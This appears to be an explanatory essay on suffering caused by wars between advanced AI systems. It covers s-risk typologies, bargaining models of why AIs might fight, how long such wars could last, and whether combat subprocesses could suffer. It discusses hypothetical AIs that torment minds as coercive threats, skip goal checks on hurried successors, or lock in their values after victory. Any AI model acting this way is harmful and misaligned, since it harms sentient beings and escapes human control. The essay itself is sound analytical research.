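# Suffering as a side effect of war between advanced AI systems

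## War, threats and the difference between them

A war between advanced AI systems could cause suffering that none of the systems wanted or had any use for. Suppose two AI systems have each built machinery around the same star, and each wants all of the star's energy to run its own computers. They can't agree on how to divide it, so they fight. They wreck each other's energy collectors, mass-produce weapons and simulate the next attack. Neither system cares whether anything suffers, but some of the programs that steer the weapons might be able to feel pain, some of the simulated opponents might be detailed enough to feel fear, and the fighting might hurt any people or animals living on a planet between the two.

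Suppose B does care about suffering, and A knows it. A threatens to create a great many minds and torment them unless B withdraws. B refuses, and A carries out the threat. They are still fighting over a star's energy, but this time A chose the suffering for its effect on B.

War here means the sustained use of force or sabotage by two or more AI-led parties to take or hold resources, with or without humans on any side. No such war has happened, so claims about one rest on arguments, formal models, the record of human wars and studies of present AI systems. A being or program is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad, and philosophers disagree about whether a program ever could.

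An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes of AI, published an early statement of the idea, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), in which "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Its purely illustrative example is an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Other writers tie the threshold to life on Earth. Max Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires several orders of magnitude more than current suffering, which excludes even factory farming. A war around one star could be horrible and still fall short of all these thresholds. To reach them, it would have to last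 very long, spread very far or involve an enormous number of sentient processes.

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls a conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broad ability at roughly human level or above) costly if some available outcome would have been better for every agent involved. This definition considers only the parties to the conflict, not their victims. Suppose the star's output is worth 100 units to each system, a war destroys 30 of them, and the winner takes the remaining 70. Whoever wins, both sides would have done better with a peaceful deal that gave the eventual winner 80 and the loser 20. If the odds are even, each side expects 35 from fighting, so before the war, both would prefer any division that gives each more than 35.

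Suffering counts toward the warring systems' losses only if at least one of them cares about it. A war can therefore do little damage to either system while causing terrible suffering to the beings in its path. It can also ruin both systems without causing any suffering, if nothing involved is sentient.

A carried-out threat is harm that a party inflicts because it had said it would, or committed to doing so, if the other side refused its demand. Side-effect suffering comes from fighting or preparing to fight and serves no party as a goal or as leverage. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* explains why the two should be kept apart. Force needs nobody's consent, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Hurting someone gains nothing directly. Except in sport and revenge, its only purpose is to change what somebody decides, so it needs a victim who can feel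 pain or has something to lose. In passages quoted by the Stimson Center, Schelling adds that brute force succeeds when someone uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when its owner holds it in reserve.

A threat that someone has to carry out has usually already failed. Side-effect suffering does not depend on failure in this way, because an attack that goes exactly to plan can cause as much of it as a botched one.

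### A test, and where it breaks down

In most cases, suffering is a side effect if the party would still act the same way if the act caused no suffering. This hypothetical removes only what anyone feels, while the explosion, the wrecked machines, the captured ground and even the deaths remain. If the party would then have no reason to act, the suffering was a goal or a means of pressure.

Moral philosophers draw a similar contrast in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard pair of cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber aims at civilian deaths to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber aims at a military target. Unlike the doctrine, the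 test here concerns only how the suffering comes about, not whether causing it is permissible, and a party that causes side-effect suffering through indifference may deserve just as much blame as one that uses suffering as a means.

Suppose AI system A blows up a power plant that runs AI system B's weapons factories, and a town on the same grid loses its heating. A would have done this even if every resident had been under anaesthetic, so the town's suffering is a side effect. If the factories instead have their own power supply, and A blows up the plant so that freezing residents will press B to make peace, the suffering is A's means of putting pressure on B rather than a side effect, even though the explosion is the same.

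A siege meant to starve a population is harder to classify, because hunger both weakens the defenders and puts pressure on their rulers. A besieger that only wanted to weaken the defenders would be satisfied if they lost their strength without feeling hungry, but one waiting for the rulers to give in out of pity needs the defenders to suffer. If that besieger has also offered terms, it uses each further day of hunger both to carry out its threat and to threaten more.

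A besieger might instead make no demand and simply want the land empty. Painless deaths would suit it equally well, so the test classes the hunger as a side effect even though starving people is the entire plan. That sounds wrong, and it is a known weakness of reasoning from intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Warren Quinn's remark that some harms that double effect seems to condemn are arguably not intentional, because the agent intends neither the harm nor anything causally very close to it. Quinn preferred to distinguish direct from indirect harmful agency. The test is still usable for the narrower purpose of separating leverage from everything else, because this besieger is not bargaining with anyone.

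When an AI system promises retaliation in advance, its motive has to be judged from when it made the promise. Suppose A commits to burning an inhabited moon if B seizes a mining station. B seizes it, and A's automated weapons burn the moon. By then the harm can no longer save the station, so the relevant test is whether A would have chosen this penalty if nobody on the moon could suffer. If A chose it because B cares about the inhabitants' pain, A was using the threat of their suffering to influence B.

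But A might have threatened to destroy factories that B values, along with the workers inside, whom B does not value. The threat would have been just as effective if the workers felt no pain. If A carried it out, the loss of the factories would be the threatened harm, and the workers' pain would be a side effect. Schelling's phrase "something to lose" already allows for threats of this kind. The test therefore classifies suffering rather than whole acts, and one act can produce both kinds of suffering.

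In a rescue, whether an injury is a side effect or a carried-out threat depends on whose act one is looking at. Suppose B holds a sentient hostage and A's rescuers injure the hostage while breaking in. The injury does nothing for A, which would much rather have avoided it, so it is a side effect as far as A is concerned. If B injures the hostage because it had said it would do so in the event of a rescue, B is carrying out a threat. If B had placed the hostage in the line of fire to deter A, and A's stray shot hits the hostage, then B was using the prospect of that injury as leverage. Side-effect suffering must not serve any party as leverage, so this injury does not qualify, even if A regrets it.

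The test is unreliable when an attacker has two reasons, each sufficient alone. For example, it may attack a power plant both to destroy it and to use the resulting fear as leverage. Because it would have attacked even without the fear, the test classifies the fear as a side effect, although it also served as leverage. In such cases, the definition should take precedence over the test.

Suffering might also be useful inside a program. Daniel imagines "worker" subprograms, which each do one part of a larger system's work, and in which suffering guides action much as it teaches people not to touch a hot plate. Without the suffering, such a program might stop working, and its owner would then not run it, even though nobody is coercing anybody. It is therefore better to ask whether the owner would accept a painless replacement that worked as well and cost the same. An owner who is indifferent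 to the suffering would accept it, so the suffering is a side effect of running the program.

### Why capable agents might fight

A costly conflict is by definition worse for everyone than some deal, but even clever systems can fail to find that deal. Clifton lists the ways this can happen, building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states go to war. Clifton assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own values and beliefs, and argues informally that the list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases.

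Private information is the most familiar cause. In the earlier example, the star is worth 100 and 30 is lost in any war. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 50% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance. A weak B expects 35 from war and a strong B expects 56. A can offer 56, which either kind of B accepts, and keep 44. Or it can offer 35, which lets it keep 65 if B is weak but leads to war if B is strong, and A expects 14 from that war. If p is the probability that B is strong, the low offer is worth 65 − 51p to A, which is more than 44 when p is below about 41%. A can therefore rationally gamble on the low offer, and sometimes the result is a war when some peaceful split would have been better for both sides.

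B could prevent this by proving its strength, but the proof might reveal a weapon that A would then learn to defeat. To avoid that, Clifton suggests that each side let copies of itself inspect the other's copies and report back only what the bargain requires.

Agents may also be unable to commit to peace, even if they know everything relevant. If B is about to become much stronger, A may attack now because B cannot bind itself to stay weak or to compensate A later. An indivisible prize creates a similar problem. The parties could draw lots, but the loser has no reason to honour the result unless something enforces it.

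Conflict can also arise because the parties can bind themselves, if they commit to incompatible demands. A research agenda on AI bargaining from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verifying the other side's commitment takes time, and both lock in their demands before they can do so. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* builds a general model around this problem. Each agent reports its demand and its outside option, meaning what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands add up to more than is available, each agent follows its outside option. Conflict is possible even though the model has no private information and allows only fully credible commitments, because the agents must sometimes commit before they know what the other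 has committed to.

Preferences can also make agents more willing to fight. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its aim were to minimise what the other side values, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions still matter because they shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. An agent that takes some satisfaction in its enemy's losses will accept more losses of its own. Training could produce such agents by accident if developers select systems for beating other systems rather than for absolute performance, because a system then does well by giving up some of its own score to lower another's.

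One reply is that advanced AI systems should be far better than governments at proving what they know and binding themselves to treaties. A formal result supports this. Clifton cites work with DiGiovanni showing that agents who can disclose information conditionally and make conditional commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning a stable pair of strategies that wastes nothing.

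Clifton gives three reasons why the systems might not reach that point. Building a transparent successor could take time that a rival would use to pull ahead. The ability to start a destructive war could arrive well before the ability to inspect another AI's inner workings. And a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight might be impossible to summarise, so others could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. The first two reasons apply mainly to the early period of advanced AI; the third would apply to the far future as well. Incompatible commitments could survive all of these improvements, and more credible commitment could even make them worse. The reply shows that very capable systems could have peace, but not that they would choose it in time.

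The cause of a war does not determine what kind of suffering it brings. When the two AIs in the 60% example make incompatible demands, one outside option is to seize the resource by force, and any suffering caused by the fighting is a side effect. Another is to carry out a threat to punish the other side.

### Where the typologies put war

Writers on s-risks commonly sort them by cause. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, an incidental s-risk is a side effect of the actions of agents who are not trying to cause large amounts of suffering. An agential s-risk is one that an intelligent being causes intentionally. A natural s-risk arises without any agent's intervention, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets.

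The guide lists conflict between AI systems under agential s-risks. It compares the result with the suffering that past wars caused, and explains that AIs that fail to reach a compromise may create something bad "as a strategic tactic", even if none of them wants it for its own sake. This explanation covers threats but not suffering that nobody intends as a tactic, such as that of a soldier who dies of an infected wound, which the comparison with past wars surely has to include. The soldier's suffering is incidental by the guide's definition, but the guide's examples of incidental s-risks are forced computational labour by digital minds (minds that run on computers), detailed simulations for research, and the spread of wildlife to other planets. The closest of these to war is a civilisation that simulates the evolution of others to avoid harmful encounters with them. The guide therefore doesn't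 cover suffering from the fighting itself in its discussion of either class.

Baumann's typology, which the guide follows, has a smaller version of the same gap. Baumann also places large-scale warfare among agential s-risks, partly because the combatants themselves may suffer and partly because extreme conflict feeds sadism, tribalism and the wish for revenge. The combatants' suffering is a side effect, but he defines agential s-risks by an agent who "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm". His own account of incidental s-risks fits it better, since it covers agents who are indifferent to the suffering or who would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices required. This mismatch should not be given too much weight, because Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and says that the themes can overlap in an escalating conflict.

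*'S-risks'*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, draws the boundary differently again. It classes "negative-sum strategic interactions", in which the parties together lose more than they gain, as intentional harm. It also includes indifference to other groups in that class, whereas Baumann's scheme treats indifference as a mark of incidental harm. By this version, a reader could class the war over the star as intentional harm, although neither system intended any harm.

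Daniel's older scheme suits the subject better because it treats conflict as a separate route to an s-risk, alongside accident and evil intent. Daniel argues that competition over resources can cause suffering even if everyone involved considers it bad, and he cites most wars as evidence that severe suffering does not require evil intent. But he illustrates the conflict route with a threat rather than a war. In his example, an operator coerces a copied human mind by keeping her in solitary confinement for months until she agrees to obey.

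The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists a 2024 agenda, since superseded, that also focused mainly on suffering created deliberately during conflict between AI systems. That may be the right priority if threats cause more suffering than the side effects of war.

Suffering caused by threats and suffering that is a side effect of war call for different remedies. A surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats towards something harmless, could spare the minds that one AI system would threaten to torment in order to coerce another. It would not help a program that suffers while it steers a missile, since nobody is threatening that program to coerce anyone else. A warring party could avoid that suffering by using a painless program that steers equally well, if it were willing to pay any difference in cost.

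## How long a war between AI systems could last

The suffering that a war causes as a side effect depends on how many sentient beings and programs it hurts, how badly, and for how long. As an illustration, a war that keeps a million of them in pain at every moment would cause 250,000 days of pain if it ended after six hours, and about 36.5 billion days if it lasted a century. A longer war causes more suffering at any given hardware speed, but a program on fast hardware might live through a subjective week in an hour, so calendar time isn't always the right measure.

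A first strike could end a war in hours if, for example, both AI systems ran in data centres on the same planet and one corrupted every copy of the other before it could respond. But if the two systems faced each other across an asteroid belt, each building weapons as fast as it lost them, they might fight for centuries without either breaking through. The length of a war depends largely on how often a battle is decisive. If each battle has a probability p of finishing one side, and the two never make peace, the war lasts 1/p battles on average. That is about 1.1 battles if p is 90%, and 100 battles if p is 1%. Strong defences make attacks less tempting, but they also make any war that does start harder to finish.

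Distance sets a minimum length for a war between stars. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so even a perfect first strike from one to the other would take more than four years to arrive. A ceasefire order would take just as long, so distant fleets could keep fighting for years after their commanders had made peace.

### Bargaining while fighting

Most human wars end before either side is beaten. This was true of 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, according to *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007). The length of a war therefore usually depends on when the parties can reach a deal. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives an average of about 15 months for 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, 13 of which lasted three years or more. Civil wars tend to be much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least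 five years and 39 at least ten.

If a war began because one side misjudged the other's strength, fighting can correct the mistake. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war as a series of battles over a fixed number of military objectives, with an offer before each battle. One side doesn't know its chance of winning a battle. It learns from the results, which nobody can fake, and from the other side's offers, which may be bluffs. If both sides knew the odds, the side that receives the first offer would accept it and nobody would fight. Because one side doesn't, the war lasts until their estimates of the odds are close enough for a deal.

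Slantchev also claimed that the delay can be just long enough to reveal the hidden information. In a 2006 correction, he acknowledged a mistake in the calculation of beliefs behind that claim, but he could also derive the general principle from other models of wartime bargaining.

AI systems could exchange offers thousands of times a second, so they might settle almost at once. In the draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) model human wars in which a government makes offers to a rebel group and each refusal leads to more fighting. If the rebels' only secret is how much the fighting harms them, then as the time between offers shrinks towards zero, so does the length of the war. After every refusal, the government is tempted to improve its offer immediately. The rebels know this and hold out, so the government soon agrees to about what the toughest rebels would have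 demanded.

If the secret is military strength, the war can last for years however quickly offers come. In a civil war, for example, rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government can then break the deal and resume fighting. The government may therefore spend a long time making offers that everyone knows will fail, and make a serious one only when the fighting has shown how strong the rebels are.

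How quickly fighting reveals an opponent's strength depends on the pace of combat. Suppose AI system A is trying to drive AI system B out of an asteroid belt. A thinks B is equally likely to be weak, with a 5% chance of collapsing each month, or too strong to dislodge. If B is still there after 20 months, A should put the chance that B is strong at 74%, and after 60 months at 96%. Faster messages from B don't help A learn sooner unless A has some reason to believe them. But if combat moves so quickly that a weak B would have a 5% chance of collapsing each hour, A learns as much in 60 hours as it would otherwise have learned in five years.

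Learning is even slower when one side can't tell how much the other wants conquest for its own sake. In *Slow to Learn*, Spaniel and Bils found that delay harms opponents equally whether their desire for conquest is strong or weak. The way they bargain therefore never fully reveals how strong that desire is, and wars last longer. This could be a serious problem between AI systems whose goals no outsider understands well.

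### When learning doesn't help

Powell doubts that hidden information can explain very long wars. He cites Fearon's earlier observation that after a few years, both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve well. A later model by Fearon and Jin weakens this objection by showing that uncertainty about strength can sustain years of fighting. But it does not show that the sides in real ten-year wars were still that uncertain about each other.

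Powell instead points to commitment problems, which arise when power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount. A declining side may attack a rising rival, a side may strike first because doing so brings a big advantage, or a side may refuse to give up territory that would make its enemy stronger in the next dispute. Knowing more about the enemy doesn't solve any of these problems, and it can make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight in the late 1930s as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

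It is harder to see how such a war ends. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that if the parties fight because neither can trust the other's promises, it is unclear why fighting would solve the problem, short of destroying one of them. They argue that destruction itself can eventually make peace credible. In their model, the two sides bargain and then each decides whether to attack. A side that attacks while the other holds back may destroy it, but every battle uses up some of both sides' resources.

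In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, two equal AI systems and the prize they are fighting over are together worth 65 units. Each battle destroys 10 units, and a surprise attack has a 20% chance of finishing the victim. If 55 units were left, the two would settle for 27.5 each, because a surprise attack would bring only 27 on average. At 65 units, peace gives each of them 32.5. But a surprise attacker has a 20% chance of taking all of the remaining 55 and an 80% chance of settling for 27.5, which averages 33, so neither can trust the other to hold back and they fight.

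If they had started with 75 units, peace would have held. Both would know that a first battle would lead to a second, so a surprise attacker would expect only 35 units, compared with 37.5 from peace. With 65 units, the attack is worthwhile because the two sides would settle after one battle. Peace can therefore fail because both sides want it so much that neither can threaten a long war. As the fighting uses up resources, there is less left to win and the losses from another battle matter more. By the time they settle, both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

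Settlement through exhaustion depends on losses that neither side can replace, because resources in the model only shrink. An AI system that rebuilds its factories as fast as the enemy destroys them might never be exhausted enough to settle. The war could then continue until energy or raw materials ran out.

### Copying, inspection and merging

An AI system that could copy itself would be hard to eliminate. If it had thousands of hidden backups, destroying its headquarters would achieve little, and a war that might have ended in one strike could become a long search. But copying would also let each side give the other a copy to inspect, as Clifton suggests. Inspection could replace battles as a source of reliable information, so a war caused by uncertainty about each side's strength might end once the inspection was complete.

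However, an inspected copy can only reveal the information it has. Its owner might withhold information about a secret arsenal from it, or build another arsenal after the inspection. Inspection might also reveal that the other side would rather fight than accept any offer the inspecting side could tolerate. In that case, inspection would more quickly settle the question that Britain faced in the 1930s, but it would not prevent a war.

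Merging deals with broken promises more directly. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a joint successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. If both hand over their weapons and factories to this successor, neither can exploit a later shift in power. But a side that disarms first, or overlooks a hidden instruction in the successor's design, could lose everything. Systems light years apart would also have to negotiate the design through messages that take years to arrive, and then trust each other to install it.

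Clifton suggests a hierarchy of conditional commitments for handling incompatible demands. Each system commits in advance to another round of bargaining if its demands clash with the other's, and to a further round if the new demands clash too. This procedure could stop a war almost as soon as it began, but only if both sides had adopted it, because a rival that had locked in its demand without such a provision would not bargain further.

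Wargames in which current language models play heads of state are poor evidence of how long a war between advanced AI systems could last. They can show how readily a model escalates in a scenario written by people. But a game that stops after a fixed number of turns can't show how long the players would have kept fighting. The players also can't inspect each other or merge, because they can only send messages and choose moves, and a model loses nothing of its own when its imaginary country falls.

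### Torres's argument for lasting wars in space

Wars fought between stars would presumably last the longest. In *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres, now Émile P. Torres, argued that colonising space would expose humanity's descendants to catastrophic wars, and that humanity should delay it as long as possible. Torres wrote about humans and the species that might descend from them, but most of the premises could also apply to AI systems.

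The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed Torres's argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common authority fight over resources, out of fear, and to gain a reputation for violence. Peace in space would therefore need an interstellar "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep order. Torres thinks that nobody could create one, because colonies would diverge, distance would hamper communication, and weapons would be too powerful for deterrence to be reliable. The conclusion is that humanity can't rule out a catastrophic war if it colonises space.

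That conclusion is modest, and Danaher notes that Torres sometimes seems to want a stronger one. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019) quotes a passage that supports the stronger reading. In it, Torres describes civilisations that "wallow in perpetual anxiety" when they aren't fighting their neighbours, and presents this as the most probable result of colonisation. The modest conclusion, that war can't be ruled out, gives much less reason to expect a long war.

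Peace might not need a common authority. States on Earth have none above them, and some scholars argue that democracies, or countries that trade with each other, rarely go to war. Torres replies that space colonies might not be democracies and might not trade. Danaher objects that isolated colonies would have less reason to fight. If they don't compete for resources and seldom communicate, they might not care what their neighbours 200 light years away are doing. This is a good reply for colonies that are content with what they have, but it is much weaker for AI systems that can always use more energy, since these would keep expanding until they met.

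Torres makes a stronger case about distance. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, uses Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government needs its messages to arrive within about three months and its armies within about six. Gottlieb therefore puts the limit of government at around six light months from the centre, which includes Mars but not the nearest star. Ćirković, by contrast, expects serious trouble only when delays reach millennia. He compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer.

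Kohler's figures suggest that this comparison is too generous to the empires. But the figures describe rule by human officials, who need orders and may disobey them. An AI system could put an identical copy of itself in charge of each star, and the copies could apply the same law without waiting for instructions.

Such an arrangement would work only if the copies stayed alike. Torres expects human colonies to split into species with different emotions and ways of understanding the world, which would make them suspicious of one another. Gottlieb takes this worry seriously, but asks how much worse colonisation would make it, since cybernetic modification could produce very strange beings on Earth too. He is mainly answering a similar argument by Daniel Deudney, and only suspects that his replies apply to Torres as well.

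Ćirković expects minds that are no longer biological to be more peaceful, because he traces aggression to natural selection. But he also argues that an AI system that wanted to build as many spaceships as possible would beat one that wanted to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. That is also a form of natural selection, and it could favour aggression whenever aggression helps a system win.

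The least convincing premise is the one about weapons, which Torres imagines could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun, and would last tens or hundreds of millions of years. Even in smaller wars, he expects the defenders of a star system to have an enormous advantage in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. They could also destroy whatever the attacker had come to seize, while the attacker could take any of billions of undefended stars instead. He makes an exception for opponents with a huge technological gap, and admits that nobody has studied interstellar warfare seriously.

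The danger is easier to imagine within the solar system. Gottlieb discusses Deudney's fear that people could use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth. He replies that defences spread across many colonies could also intercept more of the asteroids that threaten Earth naturally, so colonisation might not raise the overall risk.

Weapons powerful enough to destroy the other side in a single attack would also make a war short. A long war requires defences that hold, which is closer to Ćirković's picture, but in his picture few would bother to attack. A lasting war between the stars would therefore need both strong defences and a motive strong enough to attack them anyway. One possible motive is fear of what a growing neighbour might become, which is the same commitment problem that Powell finds in human wars. Without such a motive, the perpetual anxiety Torres describes could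 still last indefinitely, with each civilisation arming against neighbours that never attack.

### Effects that outlast the fighting

A long war could change which kinds of AI system exist afterwards. Clifton cites work in evolutionary game theory on how spite and aggression towards outsiders can spread. War between two systems rewards spite much as competitive training does, because a system that gives up one unit to destroy three of its enemy's units gains two relative to that enemy. Spite is less of an advantage when ten systems are at war, because the eight bystanders lose nothing and so gain three units relative to the victim and one relative to the attacker.

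Indifference to suffering could spread even if no AI system were spiteful. Suppose, for illustration, that a system avoids making its own subprocesses suffer, and that doing so cuts its growth from 10% a year to 9%. If it starts at the same size as an indifferent rival, it will be 91% of the rival's size after ten years, but only 40% after a century. This disadvantage would matter little in a short war but could eliminate the system in a long one. The pressure towards indifference would disappear if painless subprocesses worked equally well and used no more resources.

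War could also hurry the combatants into building successors that they can't fully control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how this might happen in human wars that don't pit great powers against each other. Time pressure and shortages could lead the parties to deploy AI that is more capable but less reliably aligned, meaning less likely to pursue the goals its makers intended. They might also give the AI more authority because they lack people to do the work. The paper presents this as its most speculative hypothesis and doesn't quantify it.

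An AI system at war might face the same choice when it designed its own replacement. If checking the replacement's goals took a month and it expected the enemy to attack in a week, it might skip the check, and its successors' goals could drift further with each hurried generation. But Kempkey and colleagues note that military users also want systems that behave predictably. An AI system would have at least as much reason to want this, since a successor with different goals could threaten it as much as the enemy.

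The longest-lasting effect would come from a victory so complete that nobody could challenge the winner's values again. Gottlieb, following the philosopher Toby Ord, counts a collapse that permanently locks in bad values as an existential catastrophe. It would also be a suffering catastrophe if it involved astronomical suffering. A victor indifferent to suffering might run sentient programs for billions of years, causing far more pain than the war did. The war would account for only part of this suffering. If the loser was just as indifferent, much the same would have happened had it won.

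The idea that a victor's values could be permanent is also hard to combine with Torres's idea that values diverge. A victor that could copy its goals exactly to every star might keep them forever, but its colonies would then have no new differences to fight over. If goals drift with distance, the victor's values would not last, and neither might the peace it had imposed.

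## Fighting and supply processes that might suffer

A war between AI systems might be fought without soldiers, with subprocesses steering the missiles and supplying their fuel. It would be hard to find out whether any of these subprocesses suffered. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) warn that people could cause suffering on an enormous scale without realising it, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is conscious.

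It is easier to say what the subprocesses would compute. The table uses invented designs to describe six jobs and identifies the feature of each that might matter morally.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Feature that might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing damage | Readings of heat, pressure, power and lost connections | A map of faults, ranked by urgency | An alarm that persists and interrupts other work until the fault is gone |
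| Targeting | Images, radar tracks and rules about permitted targets | An aim point and a decision to fire or hold | Penalties for misses during training |
| Intrusion defence | Network traffic and logs of the system's own behaviour | Blocked connections, isolated machines, restored backups | A model of itself, needed to tell its own activity from an intruder's |
| Repair | Fault reports, spare parts and time available | A list of jobs and the movements of repair robots | An error signal that never reaches zero while the enemy keeps firing |
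| Routing supplies | Stocks, needs, routes and expected losses | A schedule for each cargo | Penalties for shortages, which may be no more than numbers in a calculation |
| Directing expendable copies | Orders, position, fuel and nearby threats | Manoeuvres, the last of which destroys the copy | Avoidance of destruction until the orders require it |

None of these features alone is enough to show that a program suffers. A thermostat's error signal lasts as long as the room is cold, a phone keeps a simple model of its own battery, and antivirus software resists attempts to delete it. But an injured animal trying to escape has a persistent negative signal, some sense of its own body and a strong drive to survive, and an advanced drone might have something like all three.

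The expendable copies are the most troubling case. An expendable drone usually has to avoid danger to reach its target, then destroy itself to hit it. Its designer could program a large penalty for destruction and set it to zero for the last few seconds. But a drone adapted from a general-purpose mind could fly exactly the same path and might have to override an aversion to destruction that never went away.

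### Tomasik's argument

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of larger systems that might count as suffering to some degree. The introduction on his website, Reducing Suffering, contains an argument with roughly five steps:

1. A subroutine takes in information, processes it and returns a result, so one can think of it as a tiny agent whose goal is to finish its task.
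2. A human also takes in information, processes it and acts. Humans do this in a much richer way, but Tomasik sees no sharp boundary between them and simpler subroutines.
3. Humans are sentient, so some simpler subroutines may be slightly sentient too.
4. A subroutine could suffer without the larger system being aware of it.
5. A very large civilisation might run enormous numbers of subroutines, so their suffering could add up even if each one suffered only a little.

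Sharing a form with sentient beings is weak evidence that something is sentient. Tomasik applies the same description to government departments and even molecules, and a description that fits so much can't be used to tell which things have feelings. The lack of a sharp boundary around sentience also gives little reason to think that a process is slightly sentient. Someone with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else.

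Tomasik uses a thought experiment to show how suffering could go unnoticed. The citizens of China act as the neurons of one giant brain, signalling to each other by telephone. If the brain had a mind, it could be happy and relaxed while the citizens were exhausted, and it would have no direct access to their feelings. Similarly, an AI commander might truthfully report that it felt fine while its missile controllers suffered. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether missile controllers can suffer at all, since it relies on people, who nobody doubts can suffer.

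Tomasik is undecided about how much simple subroutines matter. He thinks that an operating system frustrates a program's goal in a very minimal sense when it shuts the program down before it has finished, but that the program undergoes almost none of what a human suffers when dying.

Tomasik is also unsure what a simple program's goals are. Suppose one part of a drone's software votes to turn left and loses. It failed if its goal was to make the drone turn left, but succeeded if its goal was to report how good a left turn looked. He argues that only the surrounding system could determine which description is right, for example if the losing part also tried to influence the vote.

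### Pain as a way to control behaviour

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) start, like Daniel, from the idea that pain guides behaviour, but they rely less on a general resemblance between humans and programs. They suggest that pain might be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since evolution found it. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) might therefore build worker robots and software agents that felt pain, if this was the most efficient way to control them. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with each other, but a superintelligence with no rivals might have no such reason to care. It could then create vast populations of agents that sometimes suffered while they worked.

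The claim that pain is efficient needs more support. Sotala and Gloor cite a US National Research Council committee's view that at least all vertebrates should be considered capable of pain. But vertebrates share ancestors, so pain may have evolved once and been inherited. Evolution also works by modifying existing nervous systems, so pain might be the best solution it could reach even if an engineer starting from scratch could find a better one.

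Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration that build skills and relationships over time. A missile that will exist for an hour needs to dodge interceptors but has little time to benefit from new skills. If Fredrickson is right, its designer would have more reason to give it something like fear than something like joy, and war might produce agents with more pain than pleasure.

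Sotala and Gloor imagine a single superintelligence in charge of everything, whereas a war has at least two parties. The presence of an enemy doesn't protect the missile controllers much, since the enemy may be just as indifferent to them. It might help a little if the enemy could persuade a suffering controller to change sides by offering it relief, because the controller's owner would then have a selfish reason to keep its controllers free of pain.

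### Negative signals and felt pain

Engineers often train programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to choose actions with higher rewards. A drone might receive −1 for every metre by which it misses its target. The minus sign alone does not make this pain, because a programmer can change the sign without changing what the drone learns. Suppose a drone takes ten steps along either of two routes and scores −3 on one and −8 on the other. Adding one point per step changes the scores to +7 and +2, but the drone still learns to prefer the first route. If suffering depended on the sign, the programmer could abolish it by changing one line of code. When a drone's choices affect how long it survives, the programmer can keep its behaviour the same by also adjusting the score for being destroyed.

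Many programs also stop receiving rewards after training, so a trained drone may fly its whole mission without any reward signal. If the signal itself caused suffering, it would do so during training, before the war began.

Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, distinguishes information about damage from pain that an agent feels. A person playing a computer game can ignore a display showing that the character's health is low. If the game were wired to the player's vital organs, losing points would hurt and the player would have to respond. Edelman argues that a self-driving car wired similarly would feel pain when it drifted out of its lane. By this account, a drone with a broken wing might feel pain if its entire operation changed for the worse until it dealt with the wing, but not if it merely recorded the damage.

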